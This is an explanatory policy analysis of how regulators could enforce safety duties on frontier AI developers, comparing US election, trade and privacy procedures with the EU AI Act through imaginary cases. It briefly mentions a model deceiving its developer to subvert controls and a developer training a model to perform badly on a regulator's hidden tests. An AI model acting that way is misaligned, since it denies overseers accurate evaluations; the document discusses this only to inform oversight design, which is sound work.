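# Enforcement procedures for mandatory safety obligations on frontier AI developers

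## The safety duties, the companies bound by them and the stages of a case

Laws in the European Union, South Korea and several US states now place binding safety duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law needs an enforcement procedure to take a case from a regulator's first suspicion of a breach to a settlement, an order or a fine.

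A regulator may hear that a company released a model without the tests it had promised, or let its own staff use one without the promised safeguards. At that point, the regulator does not know whether the report is true, whether the conduct broke any duty, or how dangerous the model is, and nearly all the evidence is on the company's servers. Acting at once risks punishing a firm that did nothing wrong, but the model stays in use while the regulator waits for certainty.

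One solution is a staged procedure, in which the regulator must make separate findings, each to its own standard of proof, before it may penalise anyone. The standard is low for opening an investigation and higher for moving to settlement talks, a hearing or a lawsuit. Whether this suits AI depends a good deal on how long the model under investigation stays the same.

### Which companies the laws cover

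The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations in total, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A "large" frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The heavier duties apply only to large developers. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act before it came into force, repeats both thresholds almost word for word. The official text of the statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives an effective date of 1 January 2027.

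The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Any company that used 10^25 or more operations to train a model that is on the EU market must meet the AI Act's safety duties unless the European AI Office grants a waiver (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The EU can also designate smaller models that it considers a systemic risk.

Outsiders will struggle to check even whether a model exceeds the compute threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, but labels the estimate speculative. If the estimate is right, GPT-5 is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Epoch's table has no estimates for the 2026 flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A regulator may therefore have to start by asking the company whether the law applies to the model.

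### What the companies must do

The duties vary less than the thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals and finds the same four duties in all of them: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's dangerous capabilities, and take measures against the risks. Nearly all also include securing the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it. The table sets out the main duties in three regimes. The European column describes the Code of Practice, which companies may sign as a way of complying with the AI Act. Companies that decline, such as Meta, must show compliance by other means.

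| Duty | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers, with yearly review | Same, and the framework must go into detail | Signatories publish theirs, in summary if necessary |
| Assess severe risks | Summary with each new model; summaries on internal use every three months | Same | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
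| Report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Secure the model | Follow the company's own published practices | Same | Defend at least against insiders and non-state attackers |
| Submit to outside evaluation | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used evaluators | Same | Independent evaluators for new models, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" |

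Kodama and Chen note that a company's framework legally binds it, so the company writes much of the rule that the regulator later enforces. The company can also change its framework. In California, a large developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so a regulator must first establish which version applied on the day in question.

The American definition of a reportable safety incident is narrow. Under California law, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The only category that requires no physical or financial harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test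 designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk. New York uses the same wording, so a company whose weights leaked without injuring anyone would not have to file an incident report in either state. The European code gives companies five days to report such a leak. American regulators will probably learn of many suspected breaches from employees, journalists or rival firms rather than from incident reports.

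Legislators agree least about audits. According to CSIS, California legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator to their bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. New York's bill originally included such a requirement, but legislators removed it too. Illinois made outside audits mandatory in S.B. 315. This difference matters to enforcement because an auditor's report gives the regulator evidence from someone other than the developer. Without one, the regulator may not get an independent look at the model until after it opens a case.

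### One case in seven steps

Larkfield is an imaginary large frontier developer. In its published framework, it promises that outside evaluators will test any model with strong hacking skills before staff use it "extensively", a word California's statute uses but does not define. In February, its engineers give a new model, L-4, free access to the company's code for three weeks before any evaluator sees it. In March, Larkfield releases L-4 with a report stating that the company followed its framework. The dates below are also imaginary and deliberately close together. Real laws merge or skip some of these steps.

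1. Report (day 0). A member of Larkfield's risk team writes to the state attorney general. The step protects the public, because the people closest to a model see trouble first, and California forbids the employer to retaliate. Her letter matters all the more because outsiders cannot sue over a breach themselves. As the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) points out, only the attorney general can do that, although whistleblowers may sue over retaliation.

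2. First finding (day 14). The regulator's staff read the letter beside the framework. Would these facts, if true, breach a duty? Does anything besides the employee's word support them? If the answer to both is yes, the regulator has "reason to believe" that a violation may have occurred. This step mainly saves the regulator's time, since a complaint that points to no duty ends here. It also spares companies an inquiry founded on rumour.

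3. Investigation (days 15 to 74). Larkfield receives requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers: access logs, the evaluators' contract, internal messages. A careful regulator also asks for a model snapshot, meaning a preserved copy of L-4's weights, settings and surrounding software as they stood in February. The public has the most to gain from this step. The company bears most of the cost, and its trade secrets leave the building.

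4. Second finding, with a reply (day 102). The regulator sets out its evidence and Larkfield answers. Eleven engineers, it argues, do not amount to extensive use. As for the release report, its author had an email from a colleague stating, wrongly, that the evaluators had already started. The regulator rejects the first argument and finds probable cause that Larkfield broke its framework. It accepts the second and drops the charge of a misleading statement, because California excuses statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The right of reply has protected Larkfield from a bad charge. It has also saved the regulator from losing on that charge in court.

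5. Settlement or order (day 132). The two sides negotiate, a step that some laws call conciliation and require before any lawsuit. Larkfield accepts a corrective order, which obliges it to fix a named failing: evaluators will get four weeks with every future model before staff use begins. The public gets safer conduct months before a court could have imposed it, and nobody pays for a trial.

6. Penalty (day 190). Had the talks failed, the regulator would have imposed a fine or asked a court for one, depending on the law; California's ceiling is $1 million per violation. By this point the money does little about L-4. Its use lies in what other developers conclude from it.

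7. Court review (the following year, or later). A judge with no part in the case checks whether the regulator had the power to act and the evidence to justify it. That protects the company from officials who have grown attached to their own theory.

For the first 102 days of this case, nothing stops Larkfield or its customers from using L-4. Some laws address this by letting the regulator make a temporary order, called an interim measure, before its final finding.

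### Standards of proof

A standard of proof sets how sure a decision-maker must be before taking a step. The lowest standard, suspicion, justifies reading a letter and perhaps making a telephone call. The next, reason to believe, requires specific facts that point to a possible violation. Probable cause comes after the regulator has gathered evidence and heard the company's reply, and it means that a violation is likely enough to justify settlement talks, a hearing or a lawsuit. American civil trials usually require a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the claim is more likely than not to be true. Criminal courts require the highest standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt.

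The same label can mark different stages of a case under different laws. At the US Federal Election Commission, "reason to believe" opens an investigation, while at the Federal Trade Commission it supports a formal complaint, which normally follows a staff investigation. A legislator who borrows the phrase therefore needs to specify which step it permits.

The AI statutes also contain several similar-sounding standards that do not apply to a regulator's findings. In California, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" there has been a breach to report it to the attorney general, but only a good-faith belief to use a large developer's anonymous internal channel. New York applies a belief standard to the company itself. Its 72-hour clock for reporting an incident starts when the developer determines that one has happened or learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has,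 so a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its determination. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to dispute when the period began.

How hard it is to move a case through these stages depends on the duty. For a late incident report, two dates may be enough to take a case from suspicion nearly to trial. A case over a misleading statement requires evidence of what the company knew when it made the statement. To prove that a model deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk, the regulator needs technical evidence of how the model behaves, and quite possibly access to the model itself.

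### How quickly the models change

The most useful measure for that last problem is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. These 17 led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

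Epoch counts any increase in score as a change of leader, however small. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost the top place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 against 150.0, a gap far inside the margin of error. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, but did not count as a change of leader. If Epoch had counted only statistically significant gains, several leads would have lasted moderately longer.

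A new leading model sometimes comes from the same company as the one it overtakes. OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook its o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro then overtook GPT-5. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between laboratories from GPT-4 up to a more recent record score of 174. If both counts are right, at least five of the 17 changes were a company overtaking itself. Those changes are more awkward for enforcement because the company under investigation is itself replacing the evidence.

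Later releases show no sign of a slowdown. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes Claude Fable 5.2 passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On 18 November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google had followed Carbon with Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher and cost less per task.

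The safety laws' reporting deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 15 days mostly keep up with this pace. Testing takes longer, as the European code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before a release, which is more than half of a median lead. A staged case takes longer still, even when it moves quickly. If L-4 had led the index on day 0 and each lead had lasted the median time, a successor would have taken over around day 49, in the middle of the investigation, and another around day 98, just before the second finding. L-4 might still have had plenty of users by then, since Epoch's index measures rank, not use.

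Larkfield's change of models hardly affects the charge it actually faced, because logs and contracts from February are equally good evidence in June. But if the charge were that L-4's hacking skills had crossed the framework's danger threshold, the regulator would need to test L-4 as it was in February. Larkfield might no longer have that version in June unless someone had ordered a snapshot in the first weeks of the case.

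## How "reason to believe" and "probable cause" work in existing US law

The powers a regulator gains from its first finding determine whether it can make a company preserve a model in the first weeks of a case. Three US agencies use "reason to believe" and "probable cause" quite differently in their enforcement procedures, none of which was written for AI. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices anticompetitive and deceptive business practices, and California's Privacy Protection Agency enforces the state's consumer privacy act (CCPA).

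### The Federal Election Commission

The FEC's procedure is a useful model of a staged case because Congress wrote both findings, "reason to believe" and "probable cause," into the statute (52 U.S.C. § 30109).

Anyone who believes that someone has broken election law may file a complaint. The complainant must sign it and swear to it before a notary, under penalty of perjury, and the Commission may not act solely on a complaint from a person who conceals their identity from it. Within five days the Commission must notify the accused, known as the respondent, who then has 15 days to argue in writing against any action. Until the respondent has had that chance, the commissioners may vote only to dismiss the complaint.

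The Commission can also start a case from its own review of campaign reports, a referral from another agency or a self-report. The Federal Election Commission's public guide, *How to file a complaint with the FEC*, offers people who report themselves penalties 25 to 75 percent lower than usual. The same discount would make sense for AI developers, since they often know of their own breaches long before anyone else does.

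The FEC's staff lawyers, led by its general counsel, compare the complaint with the reply and recommend a course of action. The six commissioners then vote, and at least four must find reason to believe that the respondent has violated the law or is about to. The law journal article *The Positive Power of Three at the FEC* points out that a 3–3 vote therefore fails.

In a policy statement on the first stage of its cases, the Federal Election Commission (2024) sets two conditions for finding "reason to believe". The evidence must at least justify an investigation, and the alleged violation must be serious enough to warrant either an investigation or immediate settlement talks. The Commission may therefore dismiss a well-supported complaint about a minor breach. It may also dismiss a complaint that is too vague to investigate, or one where the evidence, taken together with the reply, supports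 no reasonable inference of a violation. The finding does not establish that anyone broke the law. In *Policy Statement Concerning Enforcement Procedures*, Trainor, Dickerson and Lindenbaum (2025), all commissioners at the time, describe the vote in practice as a decision that a case warrants negotiation or investigation.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *The reason to believe finding; notification* requires the FEC, after the vote, to tell the respondent which provisions it allegedly violated and on what facts. The FEC can compel evidence only from this point. It can order sworn written answers, subpoena documents and witnesses, and carry out an audit. It can also question people who are not accused of anything. If someone refuses, the FEC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The statute sets no time limit for the investigation. The two sides can skip all or part of it by settling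 early, in talks that the FEC generally limits to 60 days.

If they do not settle, the general counsel sends the respondent a brief on the facts and the law. The respondent has 15 days to answer and may request an oral hearing. Four commissioners must then find probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Section 30109 does not define probable cause or specify how much more likely a violation must be than at the first vote, but it does require an investigation, a brief and a chance to reply before the finding.

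Once the Commission finds probable cause, it must attempt conciliation for at least 30 days and at most 90. If the finding comes in the last 45 days before an election, the minimum falls to 15. Any agreement needs four votes and normally includes an admission, a penalty and either remedial steps or limits on future conduct. The agreement ends the case unless the respondent breaks it, in which case the Commission can sue over the breach without proving the original violation.

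If the talks fail, the Commission may sue in a federal district court if four commissioners vote to do so. The court can issue an injunction and impose a penalty. The ordinary maximum penalty is $5,000 or the amount of the contribution or spending involved, whichever is greater. For most knowing and wilful violations, it rises to $10,000 or twice the amount involved. These are the statutory figures, before any adjustment for inflation. The Commission may also refer some knowing and wilful violations to the US Attorney General for prosecution, without waiting for conciliation.

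The Commission can use a shorter procedure for late and missing campaign reports. After giving notice and a chance to be heard, it can fine the respondent according to a published schedule, without finding probable cause or filing a lawsuit. The respondent then has 30 days to ask a district court to review the fine. The printed Code limits this procedure to reporting periods that ended by December 2023, though the FEC's guide still lists an Administrative Fine Program among its options. The Commission must act even faster when a campaign misses certain reports due before an election. If the campaign does not respond satisfactorily within four business days of a notice, the Commission must publish its name before the election.

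Otherwise, while a case is open, neither the Commission nor anyone else may disclose a notification or investigation without the respondent's written consent. The fine for breaking this rule is up to $2,000, or up to $5,000 if the breach is knowing and wilful. The complainant may still talk about the complaint. What the parties say in conciliation stays confidential, but the Commission must publish the signed agreement. It also releases a redacted case file 30 days after certifying the vote to close the case.

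If the Commission fails to act on a complaint within 120 days of its filing, the complainant may sue the Commission in the federal district court in Washington. A complainant whose case is dismissed may also sue there within 60 days of the dismissal. The court can declare the delay or dismissal unlawful and give the Commission 30 days to comply. If the Commission still does not comply, the complainant may sue the alleged violator directly. To review a refusal to proceed, judges need to know the Commission's reasons. Trainor and colleagues recount that a federal appeals court has since 1987 required commissioners to explain in writing why they rejected the general counsel's advice at the first finding. In March 2025, a district court extended this duty to the probable cause finding.

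If both sides use all the time allowed, the notice, the two replies and conciliation take between 65 and 125 days, depending on the length of conciliation. These figures exclude the investigation and the wait for the commissioners to vote. Even 65 days is longer than the seven weeks or so that a typical leading model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.

### The Federal Trade Commission

At the FTC, a finding of "reason to believe" comes after the investigation. The agency's overview of its powers lists the demands it can make before that finding (Federal Trade Commission, 2025). Once the Commission has authorised compulsory demands by resolution, any one commissioner may sign a subpoena. In consumer protection cases, the agency instead uses a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, testimony, written answers and physical objects. A company may ask the full Commission to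 narrow or cancel a demand, and the Commission must go to court to enforce one. Investigations are generally not public, but the Commission can disclose one if it decides the public interest requires it.

When the investigation ends, the commissioners decide whether to bring a case. Section 5(b) of the U.S. Congress' *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914) requires them to have reason to believe that the company has used, or is using, an unlawful practice, and to think that a proceeding would serve the public interest. If both conditions hold, the Commission issues a complaint stating its charges and sets a hearing at least 30 days later.

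The company can settle by accepting a consent order, without admitting liability. The Commission normally takes public comment on the proposed order for 30 days before deciding whether to make it final. If the company contests the case, FTC staff prosecute it before an administrative law judge, and either side can appeal the judge's decision to the full Commission. The commissioners who found reason to believe the company broke the law may therefore also decide whether it did. If they find a violation, they order the company to stop. The company then has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order, and the court must accept the Commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them.

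The order generally becomes binding 60 days after the FTC serves it, unless the Commission or a court suspends it. If the company disobeys the order, a district court imposes a penalty, but there is usually no fine for the original conduct. The two main exceptions are when a company knowingly breaks one of the FTC's trade rules and when it engages in a practice that it knows the Commission has already held unlawful in a litigated case against someone else. To prove that the company knew of the earlier decision, the FTC typically shows that it sent the company a copy or summary. A single litigated case over a developer's false safety claims could therefore expose other developers to fines if they kept making similar claims.

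"Reason to believe" also lets the FTC ask a district court for an injunction against a practice that is under way or about to start. The court can stop the practice while the agency's own proceeding continues. Unlike election law, section 5(b) gives complainants no right to sue over delay.

### California's privacy agency

Under California's privacy law, the agency can begin an investigation without finding probable cause, which is the law's only formal finding. The California Civil Code's *Investigations* section lets the agency investigate possible violations after a sworn complaint or on its own initiative. The agency can also decline to investigate, or give the business time to fix the problem. In deciding, it may consider whether the business intended to break the law and whether the business had tried to fix the problem before learning of the complaint.

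The agency must then give the business at least 30 days' notice before it considers whether there is probable cause. The California Civil Code's *Section 1798.199.50* (2026) requires the notice to summarize the evidence and tell the business that it may attend the proceeding with a lawyer. The state's regulation 7302, *Probable Cause Proceedings*, defines probable cause as evidence that supports a reasonable belief that someone has violated the CCPA.

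The proceeding is informal and may take place by telephone. Only the accused business, its lawyers and the agency's Enforcement Division may take part. It is closed to the public unless the business asks at least ten business days beforehand for it to be open. A business that fails to appear loses its right to any further proceeding on probable cause, and the agency decides without it. The agency must put its decision in writing, and the business cannot appeal it. The notice and the decision are not public, and nobody may use them as evidence except in a case enforcing the CCPA.

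If the agency finds probable cause, it must hold a formal hearing under the state's rules for administrative trials. If it then finds a violation, it can order the business to stop and can fine it directly. The statute's basic limits are $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional or involved a child's data. If the agency finds no violation, it must publish a declaration saying so.

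Much of this wording also appears in California's election law. The California Government Code's *Service of notice of violation; probable cause proceeding private, exception* gives the state's political ethics commission almost the same rule, the main difference being 21 days' notice instead of 30. The privacy act very likely adapted this clause. If so, California has already used part of an election procedure to regulate technology companies.

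### The powers behind the names

| Finding | What it requires | Who makes it | What it permits | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEC: reason to believe | Evidence that justifies an investigation, and a sufficiently serious violation | Four of six commissioners | Subpoenas, sworn answers and audits, or early settlement talks | Not while the case is open, unless the respondent consents |
| FEC: probable cause | No statutory definition; follows an investigation, a brief and a reply | Four of six commissioners | Conciliation, then a lawsuit if four commissioners vote for one | Not while the case is open, unless the respondent consents |
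| FTC: reason to believe | Reason to believe there is a violation, and a public interest in proceeding | The commissioners | A formal complaint and trial, or a request to a court for an injunction | The complaint is public; the investigation usually is not |
| California privacy agency: probable cause | Evidence supporting a reasonable belief in a violation, after 30 days' notice | The agency, after an informal proceeding | A formal hearing, which can end in an order and a fine | No, though the accused can ask for an open proceeding |

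The names in this table are not a reliable guide to the stage a case has reached or what happens next. California defines probable cause as a "reasonable belief", which sounds much like the FEC's first finding, but it leads to a hearing that can end in a fine. The FEC's probable cause finding leads to negotiation, in which the respondent may agree to pay a penalty. If the talks fail, the FEC must ask a court to impose an ordinary penalty because it cannot do so itself. The FTC's "reason to believe" comes at about the same point in a case as the FEC's probable cause, when the staff have finished collecting evidence and the agency has to decide whether to accuse someone.

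A legislator should therefore start with the power and then choose the standard, because borrowing the words "probable cause" does not settle how much evidence each power should require. The choice depends on how much the power would harm an innocent company and how much waiting would harm the public. A request to keep a copy of a model takes up some of the company's storage and reveals nothing to anyone, so a credible allegation could reasonably be enough. Handing over the model's weights puts a valuable secret at risk and should require more evidence. An order to withdraw the model should require still more, unless there is an immediate danger.

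The FEC's first finding has another drawback, which the FTC avoids, because the FEC must decide whether an allegation is worth investigating before it can compel any evidence. This is often workable in campaign finance, because campaigns file public reports that anyone can compare with a complaint. It also protects political groups from investigations that their rivals start for tactical reasons. AI developers publish far less, and the documents that would justify a first finding are often ones that only a subpoena could obtain. The FTC's approach of authorising demands for evidence early and saving the formal finding for the decision to accuse therefore looks better for AI developers.

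The argument for requiring a finding before an investigation, as the FEC's rules do, is that investigations are a burden, especially for a company whose secrets are worth billions. The FTC's system relies on the company's right to challenge each demand, but the company can use that right only after it receives the demand. A compromise would let the regulator make narrow requests, such as for a test log or a copy of a contract, before the first finding, and use its broader powers only afterward.

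### An AI developer under the election procedure

Pellgrave, an imaginary frontier developer, promises in its safety framework that any model solving more than 60 percent of a fixed set of 50 hacking tasks will run behind a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. If Pellgrave tests a model more than once, the best result counts. In April its new model, P-2, solves 33 tasks, or 66 percent. A manager orders another run with fewer attempts at each task, and P-2 solves 27, or 54 percent. Pellgrave publishes the lower figure and releases P-2 without the filter. One of its testers decides to complain to a regulator that follows the FEC's rules.

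Her sworn account of the first run would probably be enough to meet the "reason to believe" standard. She saw the result herself, the published framework contains the promise, and Pellgrave's own release summary gives the lower score. The alleged breach is also serious because it made a model that is good at hacking available to every customer. Without her account, the regulator would have only the framework and the summary, and the summary's score of 54 percent does not break the promise. If independent researchers had measured a score well above 60 percent using comparable tasks and settings, their work might supply the missing evidence.

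To establish probable cause, the regulator would need evidence from inside the company: the logs of both runs, the messages about why the manager wanted another run, proof that the filter was off after release, and the version of the framework in force on that day. With these documents, the general counsel could write a strong brief.

Suppose Pellgrave replies that P-2's training data included the answers to eight of the tasks. P-2 solved all eight, so they inflated the first result. Without them the score is 25 out of 42, or 59.5 percent, and Pellgrave was not obliged to add a filter. If the training data included only seven of the answers, the score would be 26 out of 43, or 60.5 percent, and Pellgrave broke its promise. The case therefore depends on the eighth task. The regulator could search the training data for that task's answer, or rewrite the task and see whether P-2 still solves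 it. The second test would require a model snapshot from April, and its result would still be open to dispute, since a model can fail a rewritten task for other reasons.

If the regulator found probable cause, conciliation would suit the case well. Pellgrave could agree to switch on the filter, publish both scores and report every future test run. If it later broke the agreement, the regulator could sue for the breach without litigating the eight tasks.

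Other parts of the FEC's procedure fit less well. Section 30109 contains no step for preserving evidence. Pellgrave would learn of the complaint within five days, but the regulator could not compel it to hand anything over until the commissioners had voted, possibly weeks later. By then Pellgrave might have updated or retired P-2 as part of its normal business. An AI statute would need to require the company to preserve the model from the time it receives the complaint.

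Filing the complaint is also risky for the tester. FEC complaints must include the complainant's full name and address, and the agency sends each respondent a copy. California's AI law forbids retaliation against her, but she may not want to rely on that. A better rule would let the regulator learn her identity but withhold it from Pellgrave. Or the regulator could check her account and open the case in its own name, as California's privacy agency can.

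California's AI law has no counterpart to the FEC's four-vote requirement, since it leaves civil enforcement to the attorney general. At the FEC, the general counsel argues for a finding and the commissioners decide. An attorney general's office does both, so nobody outside the office could reject its "finding". The four-vote rule also serves a purpose specific to elections. No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party, so neither party can pursue the other without at least one vote from outside the party. An AI regulator doesn't need to guard against that rivalry, and separating the people who investigate from the people who decide could be a more useful check.

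The complainant's right to sue over inaction would also be new. If Congress copied that right into a federal AI law, it would have to choose a period shorter than 120 days because new models replace old ones so quickly.

Election penalties are easy to scale because most violations involve a sum of money, such as an illegal donation. The sum involved in Pellgrave's breach is less clear. The filter might have cost Pellgrave a few thousand dollars a day to run, while P-2 may have earned millions in the same period. A legislature could base the maximum penalty on either figure or, as California does, set a fixed ceiling per violation.

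An election gives the FEC a known date after which correcting a violation may do little good. For a safety framework, the closest equivalent is the planned release of a model. The words "about to commit" would let a regulator act if the tester complained before P-2 came out, but this would not help much in practice, because Pellgrave would still have 15 days to reply before any vote other than dismissal, and the regulator could not seek an injunction until conciliation had failed. Even if the minimum conciliation period were cut from 30 days to 15, as in the election statute, the process would be too slow to stop a release planned for the following week.

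The FEC's confidentiality rule would be the most dangerous part to copy unchanged. In an election, it keeps unproven allegations from becoming campaign material. Applied to Pellgrave, it would bar the regulator from telling P-2's customers about the investigation, or openly asking other developers whether their models had the same problem, without Pellgrave's written consent. An AI statute could keep the evidence and settlement talks private but allow a limited public warning when people outside the company need to protect themselves.

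## The European Union's procedure for general-purpose AI models

The European Union wrote its enforcement procedure specifically for companies that make general-purpose AI models, and it lets the regulator demand evidence without first finding anything wrong. Five articles of the AI Act contain most of the procedure: *Article 90* on warnings from scientists, *Article 91* on requests for information, *Article 92* on testing models, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. Most of the deadlines and procedural rights are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted on 20 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

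The Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The companies' duties had by then applied for a year. Article 88 reserves these powers for the Commission. Its AI Office carries out this work and has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026).

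Pellgrave, the imaginary developer from the earlier example, published the lower of P-2's two hacking scores and released the model without the promised filter. Suppose that P-2 is on the EU market and that the Act classes it as a model with systemic risk.

### Alerts, complaints and requests for information

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send the office a "qualified alert". Under Article 90, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), reproduced on the legal website Springlex, requires at least a simple majority of the panel to vote for the alert. After informing the AI Board, on which the member states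 sit, the Commission may use any of its investigative powers, but it does not have to.

A case can also begin with a complaint from a downstream provider, a business that builds its own AI system on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. They must also identify themselves. Complaints can concern documentation, copyright or training data and, for the most advanced models, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity.

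Pellgrave's tester could not use this channel, because she is an employee, not a customer who builds on P-2. She could use the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, which accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to the company. That is an improvement on the FEC's procedure, which would disclose her name to Pellgrave. The Commission can also act on its own monitoring, which includes checking whether companies follow the codes of practice they have signed (Future of Life Institute, *Article 89*).

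Whatever the source of a suspicion, the AI Office usually responds by requesting information. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act requires companies to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can do so without suspecting a breach and without a prior vote. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission sent its first requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

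In the first week of Pellgrave's case, the Commission could ask for the logs of both test runs, while the FEC would still be waiting for Pellgrave's reply to the complaint.

The Commission depends on Pellgrave to answer honestly. For some AI systems, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people there, as Mondaq notes, but Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power for models. Officials could not interview the manager who ordered the second run to find out why. They would have to send written questions, and Pellgrave's lawyers would help write the answers.

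A developer also has no express duty to preserve a model after receiving a request. The Commission could ask Pellgrave for a copy of P-2's April weights, but Pellgrave might object that weights are not "information" and that the Commission must use its separate power to evaluate models. During this dispute, Pellgrave could replace P-2 without breaking any rule in this part of the Act.

### Structured dialogue and model evaluation

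The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting information, again before requesting access to a model, and again before requesting corrective measures. Before an evaluation, the talks cover the company's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation sets a time limit for the talks, and a company has no right to demand them.

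Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It can do so to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

The Commission then adopts a decision that specifies the access it wants, the conditions and the deadline. The Implementing Regulation lists the possibilities, which go well beyond what an ordinary customer gets:

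- the programming interface that customers use, and internal versions of the model
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running

Under the regulation, access may include every level that the company gives its own employees, and may go further. The Commission can specify a minimum speed and capacity, so a company cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. The access must still suit the purpose of the evaluation. For example, to find out whether P-2 can attack computer networks, the Commission would probably want a version without the usual refusals, but might not need the weights.

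The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. If Pellgrave could read the Commission's hacking tasks, it could train P-2 or its successor to do badly on them, and the regulator would learn very little from the result. But the logs would help Pellgrave challenge a badly run test. They are also a basic defence against theft, so switching them off while outsiders handle the weights creates a security risk.

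Those outsiders may be independent experts appointed to run the evaluation. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with this or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. An existing contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This flexibility is probably necessary because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols. Pellgrave can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may dismiss the expert because of that objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

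### Corrective measures and binding commitments

Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" three kinds of measures from a company where necessary and appropriate, but a company that intentionally or negligently refuses can be fined. The Commission can ask the company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and the company's representative in the EU. It can ask for measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. It can also ask the company to withdraw or recall a model, or to restrict its availability.

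The first kind of request on the list oddly omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties for systemic-risk models, including testing and risk reduction. If Pellgrave broke Article 55 by releasing P-2 without a filter, the Commission could fine it for the breach, but would have to evaluate the model before requesting the filter as a risk-reduction measure. The wording of Article 93 requires no evaluation for withdrawing P-2 from the market, although withdrawal would hurt Pellgrave far more than a filter. The words "necessary and appropriate" should stop the Commission from choosing withdrawal merely because it involves less work, but a better text would let it request compliance with Article 55 directly.

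Article 94 gives companies the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), an older law on product safety. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), these rights apply unless the AI Act has more specific rules. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before taking the measure, it must give the company at least 10 working days to respond, unless urgency makes that impossible. In urgent cases, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

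A company can avoid an order by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. If the model poses systemic risk and the commitments address that risk at EU level, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by changing their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law.

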